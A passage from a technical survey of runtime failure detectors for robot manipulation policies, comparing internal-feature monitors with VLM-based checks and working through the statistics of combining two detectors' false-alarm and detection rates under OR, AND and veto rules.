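| Simulation, individual tasks held out | 14% | 34% | 26% |
| Simulation, combinations of skill and objects held out | 14% | 36% | 23% |
| Simulation, whole skills held out | 14% | 34% | 20% |
| Real robot, one task held out | 20% | 54% | 22% |

The features clearly contain some information about the type of failure, but the probe was wrong about two times in three on familiar simulated tasks and barely better than guessing on new real tasks. Its three most likely types included the right one in 56% to 60% of cases on new simulated tasks, compared with 43% by chance, and in 70% on new real tasks, compared with 60% by chance. Choosing three types out of five does not narrow down the possibilities much. Gemini's labels also served as the correct answers, so these figures measure agreement with Gemini's judgement.

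The probe was better at predicting failures. The researchers averaged the share of failures it caught before they began over all false-alarm rates from 0% to 40%, where a random score would average at most 20%. When the tests held out whole skills, the probe reached 68% on familiar tasks and 39% on new ones, while STAC reached 25% and 22%. On new real tasks, the probe reached only 26%.

### Certifying detection and false alarms together

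The same study uses Learn then Test, the method behind the abstaining text judges, to look for an alarm threshold that meets two targets. These are a limit on false alarms and a minimum for early detection, the share of failed rollouts in which the monitor raises an alarm by the time the failure starts. If no threshold passes both tests, the method reports that it cannot guarantee the targets. The study accepted a 10% risk of a bad calibration set.

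The table shows results from 14 simulated runs with different held-out tasks or random splits. Each calibration set contained 66 to 90 successes and 92 to 120 failures. The early-detection target is the highest target the method could certify in at least half of the runs.

| False-alarm target | Early-detection target | Runs certified | Familiar tasks: false alarms / early detection | New tasks: false alarms / early detection |
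|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | none | 0 of 14 | – | – |
| 20% | 35% | 7 of 14 | 10% / 58% | 16% / 37% |
| 30% | 45% | 7 of 14 | 15% / 68% | 25% / 51% |
| 50% | 65% | 10 of 14 | 31% / 85% | 59% / 78% |

On familiar tasks, every certified run met both the limit on false alarms and the target for early detection. With up to 20% false alarms allowed, the engineer could promise to catch only 35% of failures in time, although the monitor actually caught 58%. On new tasks, where the theory gives no guarantee, five of the seven certified runs stayed within the 20% false-alarm limit, and four met the 35% early-detection target.

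On the real robot, each calibration set contained only 12 to 14 successes, too few to certify the two targets together in even half of the runs. The arithmetic shows why. To find a good threshold, the method searches from 40 starting points and divides the 10% risk among them, which leaves 0.25% for each. If a threshold causes no false alarms in n successes, it passes a 20% target only when

0.8ⁿ ≤ 0.0025,

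which requires at least 27 successes. With 14, even a perfect record can certify no target below 35%. A search from a single starting point would need only 11 successes for the 20% target, but the engineer would have to choose a good starting point in advance. The robot had produced 145 successes in total, and the researchers had used most of them for training and testing.

### Explanations from inside the policy

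Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, look for parts of a policy's internal state that a person can understand. They use a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each internal vector as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. A program names these features by matching them to a fixed list of concepts, such as "gripper near the bowl" or "gripper about to close". They accept a name only if the concept is true at least 90% of the time the feature is active in rollouts that weren't used to choose the name.

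The monitor tracks which named features are active, for how long, and how often they switch on and off. The failure score is a weighted sum of these measurements, so the program can calculate exactly how much each feature contributed to an alarm.

Suppose a gripper closes before it reaches a bowl. If the feature for closing was active but the feature for being near the bowl was not, the monitor attributes the failure to the policy triggering the close too early. Someone watching the video could not distinguish this from a misjudgement of the bowl's position. A small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, then describes the result using a text record and no camera images.

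In simulation with π₀.₅, this monitor caught 99% of failures with 3% false alarms. A similar monitor that used the full internal vectors caught 95% with 6% false alarms, so restricting the monitor to named features did not reduce accuracy. But on one task with another policy, LingBot-VLA, both monitors performed close to chance. The test used only the opening part of each rollout, and most failures on that task happened later.

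On a real arm that had to put a pot on a stove and a lid on the pot, the best version caught 8 of 11 failures and raised one false alarm. Its alarms came a median of two seconds before the operator stopped the robot. With only 11 failures, the true detection rate could be anywhere from 39% to 94%. In a second task, stacking two cups inside a third, the monitor caught every attempt that failed on the second cup and none that failed on the first.

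The explanations were less reliable than the alarms. The note gave the right type of failure in 3 of the 8 stove failures that Ahmed and colleagues could check, and in 15 of 48 simulated failures of the policy OpenVLA. A simple rule applied to the same record did about as well, so the language model was not the main problem. The available concepts cover too few stages of a task to distinguish many failures. On the stove, features for holding the lid sometimes became active briefly when the robot had never grasped it.

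### Is the slow tier still needed?

These monitors differ in what they require and in how much they rely on a language model. The last row shows Sentinel's slow tier for comparison.

| Monitor | Reads during a rollout | Needs recorded failures | Role of a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| *VLA-FAIL* | features and action chunks | no | none |
| *FailureSpot* | features | yes | none |
| *Calibrated Latent Probing* | features | yes | labels the training videos |
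| Ahmed and colleagues | features | yes | words the explanation |
| Sentinel's slow tier | video and a task description | no | gives the verdict |

The first practical advantage of an outside model is that it works with any policy. A company that rents a robot may have no access to the policy's internal features, but it can still point a camera at the robot. Retraining the policy also changes its features, so the engineer has to refit an internal monitor. A VLM's prompt can stay the same, although the engineer still needs new rollouts to recalibrate any threshold.

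The outside model also compares the scene with the instruction independently of the policy, whereas an internal monitor depends on how the policy has interpreted both. If the policy mistakes a blue block for the red one it was asked to lift, its features and actions may look like those of a normal success. A probe trained on failures might still learn to recognise such cases, and 37% of the failures in the probe's main simulated dataset involved the wrong object. But the probe's performance dropped on new tasks, so it is much less certain that it could recognise them when the instruction is unfamiliar.

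A VLM can also describe in ordinary words what happened in the scene, although Guardian's errors show that the description may be wrong. Ahmed and colleagues' explanations describe what the policy registered, and their prompt forbids the language model from stating facts about the bowl or the gripper. These explanations help an engineer debug the policy, but a person called over to help the robot needs to know where the bowl is.

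Despite these advantages, the VLM adds delay, query costs and more false alarms. If a robot's failures are mostly jerky motion or repeated failed grasps, two internal scores may catch enough of them to make the VLM unnecessary. There is no good evidence yet that the scores can replace it when a robot smoothly carries out the wrong action.

The most useful experiment would run an internal monitor and a current VLM on the same rollouts, account for the VLM's response time, and report misses separately for each type of failure. *VLA-FAIL*, the probing study, and Ahmed and colleagues do not make this comparison. They also do not compare their explanations with those of a model that watches the video, or measure how many of their monitors' misses a VLM would catch, even though *VLA-FAIL* suggests combining the two.

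## How the error rates of two detectors combine

An engineer who pairs two detectors usually knows each one's error rate and needs to know the pair's. The pair's rate also depends on how often both detectors alarm in the same rollout, so the individual rates only set limits on it. Sentinel's published results show where a real pair fell within those limits.

### Limits under the OR rule

Suppose one detector raises a false alarm in 6 of 100 successful rollouts and another in 9. If the 6 rollouts are all among the 9, the OR rule stops the robot in 9 rollouts. If the two groups have no rollout in common, it stops the robot in 15. In general, if the detectors have rates a and b,

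P(A or B) = a + b − P(A and B),

because adding the rates counts every shared alarm twice. The overlap P(A and B) cannot be negative, and it cannot exceed the smaller of the two rates. Therefore

max(a, b) ≤ P(A or B) ≤ min(1, a + b).

If the detectors alarm independently, the overlap is ab and the combined rate is

a + b − ab = 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b),

which is 14.5% in the example. When both rates are small, ab is tiny, so the independent case lies close to the upper limit.

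The same formulas hold for detections, with failed rollouts in place of successful ones. If two detectors catch 65% and 88% of failures, the pair catches at least 88% and could catch all of them, since the two rates add up to more than 100%. If the detectors are independent, the pair catches 96%. Independence has to hold among the successes and among the failures separately. Across all rollouts, two useful detectors raise alarms in the same rollouts more often than chance because both respond to failure.

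Doctors use this arithmetic when they order two tests for one disease. If they treat a patient when either test is positive, they catch more cases but also treat more healthy people. Requiring both tests to be positive means they treat fewer healthy people but miss more cases.

### Sentinel's combined rates

Agia and colleagues give separate rates for STAC, the VLM, and the two combined under the OR rule. The VLM is GPT-4o except in Cover Object, where the verdict is a vote over the answers to three Claude prompts. The last column, derived from the other figures, shows the rates the pair would have had if an alarm had required both detectors.

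| Test set | Rate | STAC | VLM | Limits under OR | OR if independent | OR, measured | AND, recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close Box, mainly erratic | false alarms | 6% | 9% | 9–15% | 14% | 13% | 2% |
| Close Box, mainly task-progress | false alarms | 3% | 11% | 11–14% | 14% | 14% | 0% |
| Cover Object | false alarms | 7% | 7% | 7–14% | 14% | 11% | 3% |
| Push Chair | false alarms | 10% | 0% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 0% |
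| Close Box, mainly erratic | detections | 99% | 77% | 99–100% | 100% | 100% | 76% |
| Close Box, mainly task-progress | detections | 65% | 88% | 88–100% | 96% | 96% | 57% |
| Cover Object | detections | 12% | 85% | 85–97% | 87% | 88% | 9% |
| Push Chair | detections | 80% | 90% | 90–100% | 98% | 100% | 70% |

In three of the four sets, the pair's measured false-alarm rate is within two percentage points of the sum of the two detectors' individual rates. The false-alarm rates of a similar pair will therefore probably add up almost in full.

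The detection rates are all within two points of what they would be if the two detectors missed failures independently. The pair does well across tasks because STAC is strong on erratic failures and the VLM on the misplaced blanket. Within a single task, however, the detectors complement each other less, since the failures that one missed were about as hard for the other to detect as any others.

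Combining two scores from the same policy doesn't always catch more failures. When X-VLA stacked T-shaped pieces, the two scores in *VLA-FAIL* caught 89% and 87% of failures separately, and 89% together. Independent detectors with those rates would have caught 99% together. Both scores depend on how the policy processes the scene, which may be why they missed nearly the same rollouts.

### How far to trust the recovered rates

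The AND column comes from rearranging the first formula:

P(A and B) = a + b − P(A or B).

For detections in Cover Object, this gives 12 + 85 − 88 = 9%. Rounding can shift each published percentage by up to half a point, so the result can be off by up to 1.5 points. An error that size hardly matters for a detection rate of 76%, but it does for a false-alarm rate of 2%.

The number of rollouts is also small. The Cover Object figures are consistent with 34 failures, of which STAC caught 4, the VLM caught 29 and the pair caught 30, one more than the VLM alone. Among 44 successes, each detector raised three false alarms, and one rollout triggered both. Two independent detectors with three false alarms each would overlap on at least one rollout about a fifth of the time, so this overlap is not evidence that the detectors' false alarms tend to coincide.

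The rearranged formula also assumes that all three figures come from the same rollouts, which is probably not true of the erratic Close Box set. Under familiar conditions, the published results for GPT-4o and Sentinel are identical in both Close Box sets, including detection times, but STAC's results differ. GPT-4o's and Sentinel's percentages in the erratic set fit 22 failures and 55 successes, while STAC's seem to come from a larger collection of rollouts, averaged over three random seeds. A reconstruction from the two sets suggests that GPT-4o and STAC shared at most one false alarm in those 55 successes, which would make the AND rule's false-alarm rate there either zero or about 2%.

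### What the AND rule would have done

The AND rule has its own limits, which follow from the same formula:

max(0, a + b − 1) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(a, b).

Under the AND rule, the pair can never catch more failures than its weaker detector. In Cover Object, STAC is the weaker detector, and the rule would have missed 91% of failures. In the erratic Close Box set, the rule would have caught about three quarters of failures with very few false alarms.

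The robot stops at the earlier of the two alarms under the OR rule and at the later one under the AND rule. In Close Box, GPT-4o's answer would on average have come after the rollout had ended, and so would the AND rule's alarm.

The engineer also has to decide how long an alarm remains open for confirmation. STAC's running sum never falls, so once it passes the threshold, it is still above it when the VLM returns its verdict. But the consistency score in *VLA-FAIL* drops again when the policy stabilizes. If both detectors must alarm at the same moment, a slow VLM verdict can come too late to confirm a correct alarm.

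### What a veto keeps and what it loses

If the slow tier can only veto the fast tier's alarms, every alarm that stops the robot is one the fast tier raised, so neither the system's false-alarm rate nor its detection rate can exceed the fast tier's. If the slow tier can only add alarms, the system catches at least as many failures as the fast tier alone and raises at least as many false alarms.

A conformal bound on the fast tier's false alarms therefore survives any veto, however bad the slow tier is. It does not survive a slow tier that adds alarms. For example, suppose the VLM ignored the video and answered "failure" at random half of the time. With STAC's rates from the erratic Close Box set, the two designs would give these results:

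| Design | False-alarm rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| STAC alone | 6% | 99% |
| Random VLM can veto | 3% | about 50% |
| Random VLM can add alarms | 53% | more than 99% |

The veto preserves the guarantee on false alarms but misses half of the failures, and the engineer couldn't tell this from the bound. With the OR rule, a bad VLM is at least easy to notice, because the robot keeps stopping for no reason.

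A bound on missed failures, by contrast, holds under the OR rule but not when the slow tier can veto alarms. If an engineer has enough recorded failures to limit the fast tier's misses to 10%, the combined system also misses at most 10% under the OR rule. With the veto, it can miss up to 10% plus the share of failures that the slow tier wrongly dismisses.

### Multiplying through a triggered design

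AESOP is a veto design, because its language model runs only after a fast alarm. The system's detection rate is

P(fast alarm) × P(slow tier confirms | fast alarm),

where the second factor counts only the dangers that raised a fast alarm. In the air-taxi test of Sinha and colleagues, GPT-4 with reasoning chose a fallback for 89% of dangerous anomalies. If the fast tier caught 95% of the dangers and the same 89% applied to them, the system would catch 85%. Even a perfect fast tier could not raise this above 89%.

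The real flights used a fast detector with a threshold that caught at least 90% of recorded anomalies, followed by GPT-3.5, which chose a fallback for 82% of dangerous anomalies in the air-taxi test. Multiplying the two rates gives 74%, but this is only a rough estimate because they come from different scenes. It also assumes that the two stages make independent errors. Without that assumption, the combined rate could be anywhere from 72% to 82%. The top of that range is plausible if the scenes that trigger the fast detector are the obvious ones, which are also easier for a language model to judge.

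For harmless anomalies, GPT-4 with reasoning wrongly chose a fallback in 10% of cases. But a harmless object that stays in view can trigger the language model several times, and one wrong answer is enough to divert the drone. With five queries and independent errors, the chance of a needless fallback is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. Without assuming independence, the chance is between 10% and 50%, depending on how often the model repeats the same answer about the same scene. The two detectors are combined by the AND rule within each query, and the results of repeated queries are combined by the OR rule. The veto still preserves a bound on the share of rollouts with a fast alarm, but it removes fewer false alarms than the error rate for a single query suggests.

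### FIPER: two fast scores that must agree

The AND rule can be used without a slow tier. FIPER ("failure prediction at runtime"), by Römer and colleagues, combines two statistical scores and raises an alarm only when both pass their thresholds at the same step. Like STAC, it needs successful rollouts but no recorded failures.

One score uses random network distillation to measure how unfamiliar the scene is to the policy. A network with random, fixed weights converts the policy's internal summary of the camera image into a vector. A second network learns to reproduce these vectors on successful rollouts. The score is the second network's error, which is larger for new scenes than for familiar ones.

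The other score is the entropy of the planned actions. The program samples a batch of action chunks and divides the space around the gripper into small cells. For each future step, it counts the share p of plans that put the gripper in each cell and computes

−Σ p log₂ p.

The entropy is 1 bit if 32 plans split evenly between one cell on the left of an obstacle and one on the right, and 5 bits if each plan falls in a different cell. A policy with two clear options therefore scores much lower than one with no clear plan, even if the two options lie far apart. The program adds up the entropies for all steps in the chunk. It then sums each of the two scores over a sliding window of recent decisions, so a brief spike seldom raises an alarm.

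FIPER's false-alarm bound holds because every combined alarm requires the action score to pass its threshold, so the combined false-alarm rate can't exceed the action score's own rate. This is true whether or not the scores are related, but the bound may be very loose. If the scores were independent and each had a 5% false-alarm rate, both would alarm in only 0.25% of successful runs, and the monitor would be less sensitive than its false-alarm target allows.

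### FIPER's results under both rules

Römer and colleagues tested both rules on three simulated tasks and two real ones. The PushT and Push Chair datasets come from the Sentinel experiments. The constant threshold in the table is the usual conformal one, computed from each rollout's highest score. The band follows the average score of successful rollouts over time, with a margin that still covers the whole rollout. The stepwise threshold is set separately for each time step, so the proof does not cover it. Detection times are given as fractions of the maximum rollout length.

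| Rule | Threshold | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Mean detection time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | constant | 59% | 13% | 45% |
| AND | band | 72% | 16% | 47% |
| AND | stepwise | 91% | 35% | 30% |
| OR | constant | 93% | 57% | 20% |
| OR | band | 98% | 82% | 8% |
| OR | stepwise | 100% | 95% | 2% |

With the constant threshold, requiring both detectors to agree (AND) lowers the false alarm rate by 44 percentage points compared with OR, but it also lowers the detection rate by 34 points. Balanced accuracy is 73% for AND and 68% for OR, a small difference given how much the results varied between training runs. With the other two thresholds, OR raises an alarm in most successful rollouts, and AND is clearly better.

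FIPER's main results use the stepwise threshold, which has no guarantee and stops about a third of successful rollouts. The two versions with a proven guarantee also miss their targets. Averaged over ten targets from 1% to 10%, their false-alarm rates are 13% and 16%. Römer and colleagues point out that the tests include unfamiliar conditions, where the guarantee does not apply. They also trained the novelty network on the calibration rollouts, so it probably scores those rollouts lower than new successes, which makes the threshold too low. They suggest using separate rollouts for training and calibration, and using more of them for calibration.

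The entropy score alone caught 92% of failures with a 44% false-alarm rate. FIPER, which also requires the novelty score to agree, caught 92% with a 35% false-alarm rate. These figures use slightly different settings from the table. About three quarters of the improvement comes from Push Chair, where the false-alarm rate fell from 40% to 7% in a test of only 20 rollouts. The three simulated tasks had larger tests, and the rate fell by no more than three percentage points on each.

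Römer and colleagues also tried merging the two scores into one weighted sum. This performed no better, and an engineer would have to tune the weight for each task.

### Calibrating the pair

Separate thresholds at 5% allow up to 10% false alarms under the OR rule. The simplest remedy is to divide the 5% between the detectors, for instance by calibrating each to 2.5%. The combined false alarm rate is then at most 5%, however much the two detectors' false alarms overlap. This requires more calibration rollouts, because a 2.5% target needs at least 39 successes instead of 19. *VLA-FAIL* calibrated on 20 successes per task, which is too few to guarantee 5% for its two scores together this way. An uneven split requires even more. If one detector gets 1% and the other 4%, the stricter threshold needs 99 successes.

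Splitting also wastes part of the budget when both detectors raise false alarms in the same rollouts. A single conformal threshold for the pair avoids this:

1. Set aside some successful rollouts as a reference, and record the highest value of each score in each one.
2. In any other rollout, replace each detector's highest score with the share of reference rollouts that scored lower. This puts both detectors on a scale from 0 to 1.
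3. For each successful calibration rollout, keep the larger of the two values, Z = max(u_fast, u_slow).
4. Apply the conformal rule to Z, and stop the robot as soon as either detector's value passes the resulting threshold.

Z passes the threshold exactly when at least one detector's score does, so the bound applies to the pair. Because the threshold comes from the calibration rollouts, it accounts for how much the two detectors' false alarms overlap there.

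Suppose there are 200 successful calibration rollouts and the target false alarm rate is 5%. If the engineer splits the 5% evenly between the two detectors, four rollouts lie above each detector's threshold. If both detectors flag the same four, the pair raises only four false alarms. The joint threshold allows nine, so it can be lower and catch more failures. If the detectors never flag the same rollout, splitting already allows eight false alarms, so the joint threshold gains little.

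The reference set must be fairly large. With only 20 reference rollouts, nearly 10% of new successes could exceed every reference score on one detector or the other. They would all tie at Z = 1, so no threshold would be useful at a 5% false-alarm rate. Dividing each score by its average in the reference rollouts instead avoids most ties. The bound holds for any rescaling fixed before calibration, but a poor one lets a single detector cause most of the allowed false alarms.

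For the AND rule, the engineer can take the minimum of the two rescaled values at each step and calibrate on the highest of these minimums in the rollout. This would use the part of the budget that FIPER's separate thresholds may leave unused.

### When the VLM uses up the whole budget

Joint calibration needs a score from the slow tier. If the VLM answers just "ok" or "failure", the engineer can adjust only the fast threshold. Under the OR rule, the combined false-alarm rate is at least max(a, b), so if the VLM alone raises false alarms in 9% of successes, no fast threshold can bring the combined rate down to a 5% target.

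This is true of Sentinel in the erratic Close Box set. The measured VLM rates in the other two simulated sets, 11% and 7%, are also above 5%. The measured rate was lower only on the real chair, in a test with just ten successes.

The engineer can detect the problem with the conformal rule by treating a "failure" verdict as an infinitely high score. With 50 calibration successes and a 5% target, the threshold is the second-highest score. If the VLM flags two or more of the 50, the threshold becomes infinite and the monitor never stops the robot. A VLM with a 9% false-alarm rate would flag at least two in about 95% of calibration sets. The engineer then has to make the VLM flag fewer successes, for example by requiring more votes for a "failure" verdict, or restrict it to vetoing the fast detector's alarms.

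### The share of alarms that are real

A person who responds to an alarm wants to know how likely it is that the robot is really failing. This depends on how often the robot fails as well as on the monitor. If π is the share of rollouts that fail, D the detection rate and F the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is

πD / (πD + (1 − π)F).

The next table applies this to the erratic Close Box rates, assuming that 5% of rollouts fail, so that out of 10,000 rollouts, 500 fail and 9,500 succeed.

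| Monitor | Failures caught | Failures missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STAC alone | 495 | 5 | 570 | 46% |
| GPT-4o alone | 385 | 115 | 855 | 31% |
| Either alarm (OR) | 500 | 0 | 1,235 | 29% |
| Both alarms (AND) | 380 | 120 | 190 | 67% |

When 5% of rollouts fail, the OR rule catches every failure, but more than two thirds of its alarms are false. About a third of the rollouts failed in the experiment, and at that rate 79% of the same monitor's alarms would be real. A monitor can therefore seem trustworthy in a test with many provoked failures, then annoy users with false alarms once the robot works well. Even if a monitor caught every failure and had a false-alarm rate of only 5%, just 51% of its alarms would be real at a 5% failure rate.

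The 67% for the AND rule is much less certain, because its 2% false-alarm rate is based on at most one rollout. If the true rate were 5%, the share would drop to 44%. Requiring agreement also doesn't always help. In Cover Object, the recovered rates give a share of 39% for the VLM alone but only 14% under the AND rule. STAC rarely responds to the misplaced blanket, so its confirmation is weak evidence that the robot is failing.

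The OR rule catches 120 more failures than the AND rule but raises 1,045 more false alarms, or about nine for each extra failure caught. It is the better rule if missing one failure is worse than raising about nine false alarms. Römer and colleagues recommend it when a failure could hurt people or damage expensive equipment. They also note that in a warehouse a misplaced object is often harmless, while a person has to check every false alarm.

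In this example, adding GPT-4o to STAC with the OR rule catches only 5 more failures than STAC alone and adds 665 false alarms, or 133 for each extra failure. That would rarely be worthwhile, but these figures are for a robot whose failures are almost all erratic. If half of the 500 failures instead resembled those in Cover Object, and the VLM did as well on them as Claude did, STAC alone would catch about 278 failures and the pair 470. If the false-alarm rates stayed the same, there would be between three and four added false alarms for each extra failure caught.
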